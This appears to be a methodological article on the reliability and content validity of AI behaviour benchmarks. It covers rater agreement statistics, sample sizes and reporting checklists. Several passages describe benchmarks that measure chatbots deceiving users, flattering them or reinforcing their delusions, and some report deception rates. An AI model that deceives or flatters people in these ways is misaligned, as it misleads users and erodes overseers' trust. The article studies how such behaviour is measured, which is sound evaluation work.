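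Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring. Among those that did, 47.8% measured something that has many competing definitions or no clear one. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example and note that alignment benchmarks often have this problem.

Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, but the reviewers counted even papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The 31.2% figure for comparisons with more realistic settings also overstates how common they were. Of the 142 positive answers, 119 were for benchmarks that the reviewers considered realistic in themselves. Only 23 were for papers that compared their results with those from a more realistic setting, which is the closest thing in the review to predictive evidence.

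Exact matching against an answer key contributed to the score in 81.3% of these benchmarks, automated judges in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The reviewers' questionnaire had no questions about how many people rated each response, how closely the raters agreed or whether outside experts had reviewed the items. The review therefore doesn't establish how many of the roughly 58 benchmarks that used human ratings reported a reliability coefficient.

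### How far the reviewers agreed

Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers. Across 30 questions, their mean raw agreement was 68.1% and their mean Brennan–Prediger coefficient was 0.524, which Bean and colleagues describe as moderate consistency. But the average combines easy questions, such as whether the benchmark is publicly available (0.94), with the much harder ones that the main findings depend on. The published percentages for most questions correspond to 41 papers, presumably because five were ineligible.

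| Question | Main result | Papers on which reviewers agreed | Brennan–Prediger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define what it measures? | 78.2% yes | 22 of 41 | 0.07 |
| Is the definition contested? | 47.8% of stated definitions | 20 of 41 | 0.32 |
| Do the authors give evidence of validity? | 53.4% yes | 22 of 41 | 0.31 |
| Is there a human baseline? | 32.4% yes | 33 of 41 | 0.61 |

On the first question, the reviewers agreed on 54% of the 41 papers. Two people who answered "yes" at random 78% of the time would agree on about 66%. Fleiss' kappa, which uses a pooled baseline, would be about −0.36 if the 41 papers resembled the full set. Because the sample is small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, but even 68% is barely above chance.

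The coefficient for contested definitions, 0.32, also overstates agreement. It implies four possible answers, but the published codebook lists three. With three answers it would be 0.23, and with a pooled baseline based on the codebook's totals it would be 0.07.

Bean and colleagues chose the Brennan–Prediger coefficient because, unlike kappa, it doesn't fall when answers are imbalanced. This choice raises the average. For example, the reviewers agreed on 38 of 41 papers about whether a paper's claims stayed within its definition, which gives a coefficient of 0.85. But 96% of all answers to that question were "yes", so two reviewers answering at random at that rate would have agreed almost as often.

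The figures for scoring methods have a different weakness. Reviewers could select several methods for each paper, and the researchers counted two selections as agreeing if they overlapped by more than 30%. If one reviewer chose exact matching and the other chose both exact matching and human ratings, their selections overlapped by 50% and so counted as agreeing. The coefficient of 0.51 therefore can't show whether reviewers reliably noticed human ratings. There is no published agreement figure for the 16.0% that used uncertainty estimates or tests.

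The review is still good evidence that many papers define their subject loosely and that few compare their benchmark with real use. Errors in opposite directions may partly cancel out across 445 papers. However, the exact percentages for definitions and validity evidence deserve little weight, and a future survey that found 60% instead of 53.4% would not show progress. The disagreement also suggests that many papers are unclear about their constructs, since experts could not agree on whether a paper contained a definition.

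### Safety benchmarks and their disclaimers

Yu and colleagues drew their 210 benchmarks from machine learning, NLP and fairness conferences, and from preprints. They coded papers in batches until new batches revealed no new patterns, at about 160, then continued to 210 to make sure. This is a sensible way to discover what kinds of shortcomings exist, but it doesn't make the percentages representative. They also defined safety broadly, so the sample includes both tests of chatbots and a study of converting C programs into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors.

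Their counts include several that bear on content validity:

- 79 benchmarks (38%) explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard;
- 72 (34%) specified which risks they did not cover;
- 36 (17%) distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those justified the levels;
- 143 (68%) tested only single exchanges.

For roughly two thirds of these benchmarks, an expert panel would have had no explicit list of exclusions to work from. In the 22 benchmarks with unjustified severity levels, raters might agree that a response was a 4 out of 5 without anyone knowing whether a 4 was twice as bad as a 2.

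A much higher share of the benchmarks, 94%, acknowledged uncertainty, but typically through disclaimers. The coding table in the appendix has a single column for this, which covers sensitivity to wording, random variation in responses, sampling error and disagreement between evaluators. A benchmark could therefore receive a tick whether its authors calculated Krippendorff's alpha or merely warned that results might vary. Yu and colleagues observe that practical efforts to reduce uncertainty mostly focus on evaluators and annotators, using voting and agreement statistics. They don't count how many benchmarks made such efforts, so the share of safety benchmarks that report rater agreement is unknown.

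Their own coding was less independent than the double review by Bean and colleagues. Two authors practised on ten benchmarks and discussed their differences, then one author coded each benchmark and another reviewed the result. This catches slips, but the reviewer starts from the first author's coding. The method description gives no agreement coefficient, so readers can't tell which of the counts involved difficult judgements.

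### What papers disclose about their annotators

A 2023 survey of 591 dataset papers by Klie and colleagues provides a baseline. Of those papers, 314 used people to annotate or validate the data. About half of the 314 reported agreement between annotators, and about half of the papers that reported it didn't interpret the value. The samples used to calculate agreement were often too small to support firm conclusions, and few papers mentioned annotator training or pilot studies. The researchers rated quality management as subpar in 30% of the papers they annotated.

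Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted annotation tasks rather than papers, because one paper may have experts label a dataset and crowdworkers rate a model's output. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 26 details about each task from papers in the main NLP conferences and one journal. The percentages below come from their counts.

| Detail reported | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) |
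|---|---|---|
| An agreement measure | 34% | 42% |
| Number of raters per item | 69% | 63% |
| Total number of raters | 49% | 68% |
| Where the raters came from | 87% | 92% |
| Training | 13% | 21% |
| Language proficiency | 18% | 26% |
| Age | 1% | 7% |
| Gender | 1% | 8% |
| Usable guidelines | 20% | 40% |
| A method of resolving disagreements | 23% | 24% |

58% of recent tasks had no reported agreement measure. The paper reports 48.3% because it divides by the number of measures mentioned, and some tasks have several. Agreement doesn't apply to every task, since nobody expects summaries written by different people to match. But even after excluding all 200 recent tasks in which annotators wrote or rewrote text, 53% of the rest had no reported agreement measure. Some of those had only one rater, so agreement couldn't be calculated and the labels rested on one person's judgement.

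Klie and colleagues found that about half of papers introducing datasets reported agreement, but a paper with three tasks could qualify by reporting it for one, so the newer survey's 42% is not evidence of a decline. Within the newer survey, reporting of agreement improved over time, but reporting of the number of raters per item got worse. For more than a third of recent tasks, a reader can't tell how many people labelled each item.

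Papers now usually disclose where raters came from, though the description may be only "crowdworkers" or "students". Far fewer give details that might explain a difference in severity like the one between Asian and White raters in DICES. Documentation was no better overall for tasks on hate speech, bias and other subjective topics, where annotators' backgrounds matter more.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found that researchers describe their annotators less fully when evaluating a model's output than when building a dataset, more often omitting recruitment, pay, training and quality control. Raters in a behaviour benchmark usually judge a model's output, so the overall percentages may overstate how fully benchmark papers describe them. The sample probably also makes reporting look more complete than it is, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues selected papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned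 annotators, human evaluation or similar terms.

Gemini, the language model used to extract these details, was about as reliable as a person. On a test set that people had coded and then settled by discussion, its answers had a mean Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 with the settled answers, compared with 0.59 between two people working independently. The comparison slightly favours Gemini, because settled answers contain fewer errors than one person's. Its reliability varied by question, with an alpha of 0.74 for the agreement measure, 0.56 for the number of raters per item and 0.38 for where the raters came from. The finding that most tasks lack an agreement measure is therefore better supported than the finding that 92% disclose the source of their raters.

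One row of the paper's results is unusable because it counts 1,894 of the 1,901 recent tasks as having a reported agreement value, although 1,103 of them had no agreement measure. The extraction program probably counted the words "not reported" as a value.

### The missing count of expert panels

None of the four surveys counts formal content-validity panels. Bean and colleagues asked whether authors discussed validity, which could range from a sentence of justification to a panel with published votes. Yu and colleagues asked whether definitions had an external basis, which a developer can provide by citing a regulation. The two annotation surveys cover people who label data but have no category for those who judge whether an item belongs in the test.

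Published panels such as MIRROR-Eval's are hard to find, so they are probably rare, but nobody has established how rare. Some developers may also have consulted experts and mentioned it only briefly. A survey could measure how rare these panels are by recording, for each benchmark, whether people outside the team rated the items, how many did, what question they answered, and whether the results for each item were published.

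The work would be fairly cheap. Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent €8,300 on extraction from 1,995 candidate papers, about €4 per paper, and an estimated €6,300 of staff time on the test set. At the same rate, extraction for all 210 safety benchmarks would cost less than €1,000. Most of the cost would be having people code enough papers to check the results.

### BenchRisk and the ways a benchmark can fail

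In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor and colleagues (2025) examined how someone might draw a wrong conclusion from a benchmark, rather than counting good practices. They studied 26 popular benchmarks and compiled 57 failure modes and 196 measures that could make a failure less likely or less serious. They then built BenchRisk, a benchmark for benchmarks, which scores each one according to the measures its developers had taken.

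The scores cover five dimensions: comprehensiveness (gaps in coverage), correctness (systematic error), consistency (variation between runs), intelligibility (whether readers can understand what a score means), and longevity (whether the benchmark stays useful as developers train on it or adapt to it). All 26 benchmarks had significant risks on at least one dimension.

BenchRisk improves on a simple tally of reporting by separating omissions that lead to different mistakes, such as a missing reliability coefficient and a missing hazard category. Content-validity panels mainly address comprehensiveness, while independent raters can reveal problems with consistency and, if the reference labels are sound, correctness.

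However, BenchRisk's scores depend on judgements about how likely and how serious each failure is. Yu and colleagues cite it as an example of multiplying probability by severity, and note the long-running objection that such methods can miss failures arising from interactions between people and systems. Its list of 57 failure modes is more useful as a checklist for developers than as proof that a high-scoring benchmark is safe to rely on.

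### What reporting guidelines require

No existing guideline covers both panels and raters thoroughly. The most detailed rules for agreement studies come from medical research, in the *Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* (GRRAS), which Kottner and colleagues published in 2011. Its 15 items require authors to describe the raters and what they rated, explain how they chose the number of raters and of things rated, state whether the ratings were independent, and report the statistical uncertainty of the result. Klie and colleagues call GRRAS a good start but warn that it may need adapting for NLP.

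The COSMIN guidelines for health questionnaires cover content instead, and they look for evidence from patients as well as professionals.

The two AI checklists are broader and less exact. Bean and colleagues want developers to "verify the quality and relevance of all task items" but don't say who should do this or how. They ask for raters' demographics and for metrics that preserve variation in subjective labels, but not for an agreement coefficient. Yu and colleagues do ask for a coefficient, and their 37-item checklist also calls for affected communities to assess whether the scenarios reflect harms they experience. This is the closest either checklist comes to a content-validity panel.

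| Requirement | GRRAS | COSMIN (content validity) | Bean and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside judgement of relevance | no | yes | no method specified | affected communities |
| Check for missing content | no | yes | state exclusions | state exclusions |
| Description of raters | yes | no | demographics | selection and possible bias |
| Independent ratings | yes | no | no | no |
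| Agreement coefficient | yes, with uncertainty | no | no | yes |

A checklist item can also be too easy to satisfy. Yu and colleagues applied their 37-item checklist to AIR 2024 and found that the benchmark fully met seven items, including inter-rater reliability. The evidence for that item was a kappa of 0.86 between the automated judge and human raters, which doesn't show how closely the human raters agreed with one another.

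Combining the four guidelines with the methods described in earlier sections gives the following contents for a complete report:

1. The definition of the construct, the source of that definition, and the situations the benchmark leaves out.
2. Where the items came from and how many cover each part of the construct.
3. The number of experts on the panel, their relevant experience, how the developers recruited them and any ties to the developers.
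4. The exact questions the experts answered, the rating scale, and whether they rated alone before any discussion.
5. The votes on every item and rubric criterion, the threshold for keeping one, and the experts' answers about missing content.
6. Changes made after the review, and whether anyone rated the new version.
7. The number of raters in total and per response, with their recruitment, training, language skills and relevant background.
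8. How the developers chose the responses for the reliability check, why they chose that number, and whether raters knew which model had written each response.
9. The table of counts from before any discussion, agreement on each category, and a named coefficient with its confidence interval.
10. The procedure that turned several raters' labels into one reference label.
11. For an automated judge, the model version, prompt and settings, and a comparison with human labels for each tested model.
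12. The uncertainty of the final scores.
13. The rubric, the instructions and the individual ratings, or the reason for withholding them.

The items on the reliability check come mainly from GRRAS, and those on relevance and missing content mainly from COSMIN. Most of the items on definitions, exclusions, and model and prompt versions come from the two AI checklists. A benchmark with an answer key could skip much of the list, but one that measures flattery or crisis responses needs nearly all of it.

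Kunilovskaya and colleagues provide some evidence on whether checklists change what authors report. They compared reporting trends before and after 2022, when the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main NLP conferences, introduced a checklist with questions about data, annotation and ethics. For each task, they calculated the share of applicable details that papers reported. Reporting improved steadily from 2018 to 2021, improved slightly in 2022, and then improved more slowly than before.

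This doesn't prove that the checklist failed. It may have formalised habits that were already spreading, partly because another major conference had introduced a similar checklist in 2021. Differences between the conferences narrowed afterwards. But the slowdown affected both dataset construction and model evaluation, so the growing number of poorly documented evaluations can't fully explain it. Bean and colleagues recommend that authors publish the completed checklist as an appendix and give a reason for each item they skip. This seems more promising than a form that only organisers and reviewers see, because readers could tell whether a panel never met or the paper simply failed to mention it.

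## Common shortfalls of small benchmarks and how many items and raters they need

Small teams often publish an agreement coefficient to two decimal places after calculating it from 50 or 100 responses, which is too few for that precision. They also tend to have few raters and few independent items, and each of these three limits affects the results differently.

### How precise a small agreement study is

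For two raters, a rough standard error for kappa is

standard error = √(observed × (1 − observed) / n) / (1 − expected)

where n is the number of responses. The 95% interval is kappa plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the balanced set of 100 invented responses, raw agreement was 0.90 and expected agreement 0.50, so the standard error is 0.03 / 0.50, or 0.06. The kappa of 0.80 therefore has an interval of about 0.68 to 0.92. With the same agreement on only 50 responses, the interval would be about 0.63 to 0.97, which leaves open whether the labels meet Krippendorff's lowest standard or exceed his highest.

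In the rare-harm set, expected agreement was 0.870, so the same formula divides by 0.130 and the standard error rises to 0.23. Kappa is also 0.23, and its interval runs from −0.22 to 0.68. A fuller formula that also accounts for uncertainty in expected agreement gives −0.09 to 0.56. Both intervals include zero, so 100 responses are too few to show that the raters agreed more than chance would predict.

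To get within 0.1 of the true kappa, the raters would need about 140 responses in the balanced case and more than 1,000 in the rare-harm case. Instead of adding more responses with the same mix, it usually takes less work to find more unsafe ones, for example by oversampling those that an automated judge has flagged. The team then has to report this, because kappa will apply to the enriched sample, not the whole benchmark.

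Resampling, or bootstrapping, gives an interval without a formula and works for any coefficient. The team draws 100 responses at random from its 100 labelled ones, putting each back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the coefficient, repeats the process a few thousand times and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy in models that process images, did this for 200 items with 2,000 resamples. But resampling can't make up for having too few examples. In the rare-harm set, both raters said "unsafe" on only two responses, and about 13% of resamples would contain neither.

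### Responses that share an item

The 100 invented responses come from only 50 items, because two models answered each one. If an item is ambiguous, raters may well disagree about both answers to it. The team should therefore resample items instead of responses, drawing 50 items with replacement and keeping both responses to each. Resampling responses individually will usually make the interval too narrow.

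Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, shows how much this can matter for a benchmark's scores. The audit has 8,830 responses but only 350 prompts. The intraclass correlation by prompt is 0.171, meaning that about 17% of the variance in scores comes from differences between prompts. The usual correction divides the number of responses by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

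where m is the average number of responses per prompt, here about 25. The design effect is about 5, so the 8,830 responses carry roughly as much information as 1,716 independent ones. Keough acknowledges that the published intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow.

In *LH-Deception* (2025), which simulates long business interactions, the automated judge and three expert annotators reached a kappa of 0.732 on 155 rounds from only ten interactions. If rounds from one interaction resembled each other as much as Keough's responses to one prompt did, the 155 rounds would carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. The true number could be higher or lower, and ten interactions are too few to estimate it well.

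A perfect score on a small benchmark also doesn't rule out a failure rate of several percent. A model with a true failure rate of p passes 50 independent items with probability (1 − p)^50. This is 5% when p is 0.058, so a model that passes all 50 could still fail nearly 6% of the time. After a perfect score, this 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of items. Fifty rewordings of five false claims don't count as 50 independent items, and asking the same 50 questions ten times mainly shows how consistent the model's answers are.

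### How many raters to average

When a benchmark uses the mean of several ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts its reliability from that of a single rater. If r is the reliability of one rater and k the number of raters,

reliability of the mean = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had a single-rater reliability of 0.27. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, the mean score of eight such raters would have a reliability of 0.747, and the mean of nine would have 0.77, so a team that wanted at least 0.75 would need nine.

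| Reliability of one rater | Raters needed for 0.75 | Raters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 9 | 25 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 14 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 4 |

Improving the rubric may be a cheaper way to reach the target reliability than adding raters. If clearer criteria raised the reliability of one rater from 0.27 to 0.50, the average score from three raters would be about as reliable as the average from nine raters using the original criteria.

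The formula treats raters as interchangeable and their differences as noise that averages out, which fits poorly when raters hold different standards. Suppose half of all clinicians think a chatbot must state that it is an AI, and half don't. A random panel of nine will have a majority in favour of the rule half the time, the same chance as a single clinician favouring it, so adding clinicians doesn't make the majority label more stable. The mean score does become more stable, but it is a compromise between two standards, which is why Jafari and colleagues objected to averaging.

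### More items or more ratings per item

A team with money for 1,000 labels could get one label for each of 1,000 responses or ten for each of 100. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied this choice with three datasets that have unusually many raters:

- DICES, the 350 provocative conversations that Aroyo and colleagues had 123 people rate in full;
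- Toxicity, with 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters, who worked in batches of 20 comments;
- D3code, with 4,554 items that 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness.

Each simulation draws items and raters from one of these datasets to make a human reference, then generates labels for two imaginary models. Model A's labels come from a fresh draw of human raters on the same items, and Model B's come from a similar draw with a fraction of the labels altered at random (30% in the main results). A good study design should show that A matches the human reference better than B. Pandita and colleagues repeated the sampling 1,000 times for each setting and looked for the smallest number of labels that gave a p-value below 0.05.

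The "multi-level" part concerns the raters. A severe rater is severe on many items, so that rater's labels aren't independent. A simpler simulation misses this because it draws new raters for every item. For DICES, the researchers therefore drew one set of raters and kept it for all items. For Toxicity, they drew whole batches of items, each with its own raters. These are the results for two of their eight measures, accuracy against the most common label and the average error in the shares of raters who chose each label.

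| Dataset | Same raters kept across items | Labels needed for accuracy (per item) | Labels needed for error in shares (per item) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | no | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (40) |
| DICES | yes | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| Toxicity | no | 500 (1) | 500 (9) |
| Toxicity | yes, within batches | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (20) |
| D3code | no | 10,000 (100) | 1,000 (100) |

Keeping the raters together raised the p-values, and on Toxicity it increased the number of labels needed to show a difference in accuracy fivefold. Smaller differences between the models were even harder to detect. When only 20% of B's labels were altered, 50,000 labels weren't enough to show a difference in accuracy on DICES.

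Pandita and colleagues advise dataset builders to consider collecting more than the usual three to five ratings per item. Their evidence supports this for measures that compare the whole spread of opinion, particularly on DICES. The best number of ratings ranged from 1 to 100 depending on the dataset and measure, so the evidence doesn't support a universal number. Three to five ratings were best for only one of the eight measures, and only on Toxicity. But "best" means the lowest p-value at the smallest sufficient budget, so five ratings may often have done nearly as well.

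Behaviour benchmarks also differ from the simulation in ways that favour more items. Spending 1,000 labels at 100 per item leaves ten items, which might distinguish A from B but can't cover a construct such as flattery. In the simulation, B's errors fall at random across the items, whereas a real model may fail only with angry users or only on medical questions. A and B also produce labels that should match human ones, so they are more like two automated judges than two chatbots.

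A pilot with few raters may not show how many the full study needs. When the researchers cut DICES to five raters and reran the simulation, the results began to resemble those for Toxicity, which they suspect is because both sets had few raters. A small team could sensibly fill every part of its coverage plan first, collect three labels per response, and then buy extra labels for responses the raters disagree on. It should calculate agreement from only the first three labels, because the extra ones all go to difficult cases.

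### Four small benchmarks compared

Psychosis-bench, described in *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025), tests whether chatbots reinforce delusions. It has 16 scenarios in eight pairs, and each scenario consists of 12 messages from a user who becomes steadily more delusional. In one scenario of each pair, the user states the delusion and harmful plans openly, and in the other the user only hints at them. Eight models answered every scenario, and GPT-4o-mini scored the replies for confirming delusions, enabling harm and offering help. One clinician, the first author, wrote and validated the scenarios. The main text reports no panel and no human labels to compare with GPT-4o-mini's.

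The study has 1,536 conversation turns but only eight underlying stories. The small number of stories matters little for the largest differences between models. On a scale from 0 to 2, where higher is worse, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.26 for confirming delusions and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.34. With 16 scenarios, the difference of 1.08 has an interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.4, if the scores GPT-4o-mini assigned are sound. But GPT-5 averaged 0.42, and its true difference from Claude Sonnet 4 could plausibly be zero.

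The models also did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion (p < 0.001), but that test treats eight models' results on the same story as separate evidence. With one result per story, a sign test would give p = 0.008 if all eight stories went the same way and 0.07 if one didn't. Comparisons between types of harm are weaker still, because some types appear in only one story. Au Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that the modest number of scenarios makes it difficult to draw conclusions about themes and harms.

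*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent benchmark, has 500 scenarios. It scores sycophancy separately from empathy, so a chatbot doesn't fail merely for acknowledging a user's feelings. The scenarios cover every combination of ten rules, six areas of life and three levels of severity, which makes gaps easy to see. Each combination has at least three scenarios for the seven sycophancy rules and at least two for the three empathy rules. A language model played the user, and another, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored each conversation from 1 (pass) to 4.

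Three people labelled the validation set, and one labelled the held-out test set. On sycophancy, the weighted kappa among the human raters was 0.60. The judge's agreement with human labels was 0.75 on the validation set and 0.63 on the test set, and the test figure is the better guide to new conversations. But these coefficients use quadratic weights, so a 1 and a 2 count as eight-ninths of an agreement, even though the published failure rate counts a 1 as a pass and a 2 as a failure. About two-thirds of the sycophancy failures under the standard prompt scored exactly 2, so the judge could have a respectable weighted kappa and still be unreliable at telling a 1 from a 2, the distinction that decides most failures. The main text gives no agreement figure for the pass-or-fail split.

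How the team selected scenarios also affects the scores. The team wrote two candidates for every slot, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, they kept that one. This model is also among the eight in the results, so its failure rate of 42.3% is probably too high relative to the others. The selection method also means that none of the rates estimates how often a model flatters ordinary users.

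Keough, three relatives and one other person from the same circle checked the judge's labels for the Gemini audit. They labelled 73 responses, chosen because the judge's repeated scores for them had varied. Across the full set, the judge's verdicts were unanimous on about 98% of responses. Kappa between the judge and the human consensus was 0.78, with an interval of 0.42 to 1.00. The interval is wide because the raters agreed that only nine responses were sycophantic, and the judge missed three of those.

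The human raters agreed moderately on whether a response was sycophantic (a mean kappa of 0.52 across all pairs) but poorly on how sycophantic it was (0.21). Their sycophancy and compliance scores had a correlation of 0.71, while the judge's scores for the same responses had a correlation of only 0.07. The raters and the judge evidently applied the rubric differently. A panel that rated the criteria against both definitions, as Colquitt and colleagues recommend, might have caught this before any labelling.

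Keough is unusually open about these problems. An earlier version of the paper reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, which the current version withdraws. The figure apparently came from 18 responses and three raters, chosen after excluding a fourth who agreed with none of the others. It can't be reproduced from the individual ratings, which are public. Outsiders couldn't have checked it if the release had contained only consensus labels.

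The last of the four, *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), concerns deception in software work. It turns 60 basic scenarios into 720 test cases by combining each with two kinds of deception, three levels of inducement and two languages. In "active" cases, the user asks for something impossible, and the model deceives if it recognises this but presents the goal as achievable. In "passive" cases, the user asks for help in misleading someone else. An outside panel might have questioned whether both belong under "deception", since the second resembles compliance with a harmful request. The distinction affects the results, as GPT-5.5 deceived in 2.5% of active cases and 44.2% of passive ones without added inducement.

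Two researchers independently labelled 100 of the 5,040 responses, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed on 92% of active responses and 90% of passive ones, but the paper reports no chance-corrected coefficient or table of counts. If 64% of the passive sample was deceptive, as in the full results without inducements, 90% agreement gives a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.78. If 90% of the sample was deceptive, kappa would be 0.44.

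Liu and colleagues chose Kimi-K2.6 as the judge because it matched the settled labels on 94 of the 100 responses, compared with 89 and 88 for two other candidates. Choosing a judge and reporting its accuracy on the same sample tends to overstate that accuracy. Kimi is also one of the seven models under test, and 100 responses provide only about 14 per model for checking whether it favours its own. The researchers did resample by original scenario when they compared conditions, which avoided treating 720 related cases as independent.

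| | Au Yeung and colleagues | Pulipaka and colleagues | Keough | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 16 scenarios in 8 pairs | 500 scenarios | 350 prompts | 60 scenarios in 720 versions |
| Human raters | none reported | 3, then 1 on the test set | 5, including the author and 3 relatives | 2, and a third for disputes |
| Overlap between raters | none | validation set | 73 responses, about 3 ratings each | 100 responses |
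| Agreement between people | none | weighted kappa 0.60 (sycophancy) | kappa 0.52 (verdict), 0.21 (severity) | 92% and 90%, uncorrected |
| Judge against people | none | weighted kappa 0.63 on the test set | kappa 0.78 | 94%, uncorrected |
| Interval for agreement | none | none in the main text | 0.42 to 1.00 (judge) | none |
| Outside expert panel | none reported | none reported | none reported | none reported |

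### The usual shortfalls and their remedies

Other recent papers have similar gaps. *Four Bridges* (2026), which measures deception in a game between AI agents, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 among three annotators, who labelled 24 of its 392 runs, three for each model. For two raters with a kappa of 0.71 on 24 cases split evenly between two labels, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.43 to 0.99, and a third rater would narrow it only somewhat.

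Raw agreement can hide differences in reliability between criteria. In a pilot reported in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators, two of them authors, labelled 48 interactions on several criteria. Pairs of annotators agreed 80.6% of the time on one criterion and 83.3% on another, but alpha was 0.46 for the first and 0.64 for the second.

Relying on one automated judge can also change the main result. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compared its judge's labels with those of three other models on 600 responses. Kappa was 0.63 and 0.60 with two of them but only 0.39 with the third, whose labels differed on three responses in ten. The reported rate of deception therefore depends partly on the choice of judge, though the comparison alone doesn't show which judge was right.

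| Shortfall | Effect | Cheapest remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Authors are the only experts or raters | Shared assumptions look like agreement | Recruit one outside rater, and a few outside experts for an hour or two each |
| Raters overlap on a small or unusual subset | The coefficient may not apply to the other responses | Draw the subset at random within each model; if unsafe responses are rare, add more and report them separately |
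| Only raw agreement | Readers can't tell whether raters recognise the rare label | Publish the table of counts |
| No interval | A coefficient from 24 cases looks as firm as one from 2,000 | Resample by item |
| Labels released only after merging | Nobody can recalculate agreement or find an unusually severe rater | Release one row per rater and response, with anonymous rater codes |
| One judge model | Its blind spots become the benchmark's results | Run a judge from another developer on a few hundred responses |
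| No coverage check | A high score may hide a whole untested kind of failure | Count the items in each part of the domain and ask experts what is missing |

Most of these remedies take a few hours. Publishing the counts, the interval and the individual labels takes almost no extra work once the raters have finished, so a limited budget is a poor excuse for omitting them. Recruiting outsiders is harder. If a team can recruit only one, an outside rater who works from the written rubric alone is probably the better choice if the benchmark's definition is precise, and an outside expert if it is still vague.

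### What a small benchmark can do well

Fifty items that sample a well-defined domain evenly can give a better estimate of a model's failure rate than thousands of variations on a few templates. The first version of the MLCommons safety benchmark had 43,090 items but covered only seven of its 13 hazards. With a small set, people can also read every response, so there is no need for an automated judge.

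The strongest statistical support for short tests comes from Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected up to 192 models' answers to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. Using three-quarters of the models, they estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates models that behave differently. They used these estimates to build short tests, then checked those tests on the remaining quarter of the models.

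Three fixed tests of 25 items each preserved much of the ranking from the full results, with rank correlations of 0.94 for strictness in refusing requests, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for harm that depends on context. Random sets of 25 items reached 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87. Adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the model's earlier answers, reached 0.92 to 0.94 on three of the benchmarks with only about ten items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also found adaptive testing effective on safety benchmarks. Careful selection matters most when the test is very short. At 50 items, random selection estimated the full score at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

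These results are more useful for shortening an existing benchmark than for writing a new one. The researchers could pick 25 informative items only because they already had thousands of items and answers from well over 100 models. The models also ranged from one billion to about a trillion parameters, and it is easier to rank such a varied group than to separate two leading models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that the same items may not remain informative for future models.

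A short test can preserve the full benchmark's ranking of models and still have poor coverage, because it is compared only with the full benchmark. If the full set has no angry users, the short test can match its ranking without including any. Choosing items by how well they discriminate between models can even remove coverage. Researchers drop an item that every model fails because it doesn't distinguish between them, though it may reveal the most serious danger in the set. Likewise, if past models did equally well on medical and historical claims, a short test could omit the medical ones without changing the ranking. A new model that gives in only on medical claims would then pass. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues state that a shorter test doesn't extend the scope of the original.

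A single ranking may also combine several behaviours. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) analysed 81 AI models' results on 398 items from HarmBench, a widely used test of whether models refuse harmful requests. The best statistical model with one underlying tendency predicted answers withheld from the analysis with an error (log-loss) of 0.322. Using separate tendencies for direct requests, requests embedded in longer text and requests for copyrighted material reduced the error to 0.258. Two chatbots can therefore have the same total score but fail on different kinds of request, and a short test that reproduces the total won't necessarily show which kinds.

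### A minimum design for two people

Suppose the two developers of the invented benchmark start again, with little money and a few weeks. They could do the following:

1. *Define the domain.* They write a one-page definition of giving in and draw a grid of five subjects (history, medicine, science, law and money) by three kinds of user (polite, angry and persistent). They draft five items for each of the 15 cells, 75 in all, with a different false claim in each.
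2. *Ask outsiders.* Six experts, none of them a co-author or close colleague, first list the situations they would expect such a test to include. They then rate the 75 items and eight irrelevant control items, working alone. They also vote on each criterion in the rubric. This takes each expert about two hours.
3. *Select the items.* The developers keep items that at least five experts consider relevant, and use four from each cell, or 60 in total. If every draft is good and experts recognise a good item nine times in ten, one or two cells will fall short. The developers write replacements and send them back for a vote.
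4. *Test the rubric.* Both developers label 30 trial responses separately, discuss the differences and write every new rule into the rubric. They don't use these responses again.
5. *Label everything three times.* They run the 60 items once on each of two models. Both developers and one outside rater label all 120 responses, in random order and without knowing which model wrote them. At two minutes each, this is four hours' work per person. The outsider has the rubric and no other guidance.
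6. *Calculate agreement before any discussion.* For each pair of raters, they publish the table of counts and the agreement on "gives in" and "holds". They calculate Krippendorff's alpha for all three and find its interval by resampling the 60 items, keeping both responses to an item together.
7. *Settle the labels.* The majority label becomes the reference label. Since the two developers can outvote the outsider, they also publish the failure rate according to each rater.
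8. *Release the data.* They publish the panel's votes, the rubric, the responses and every individual label, along with the other details on the list for a complete report.

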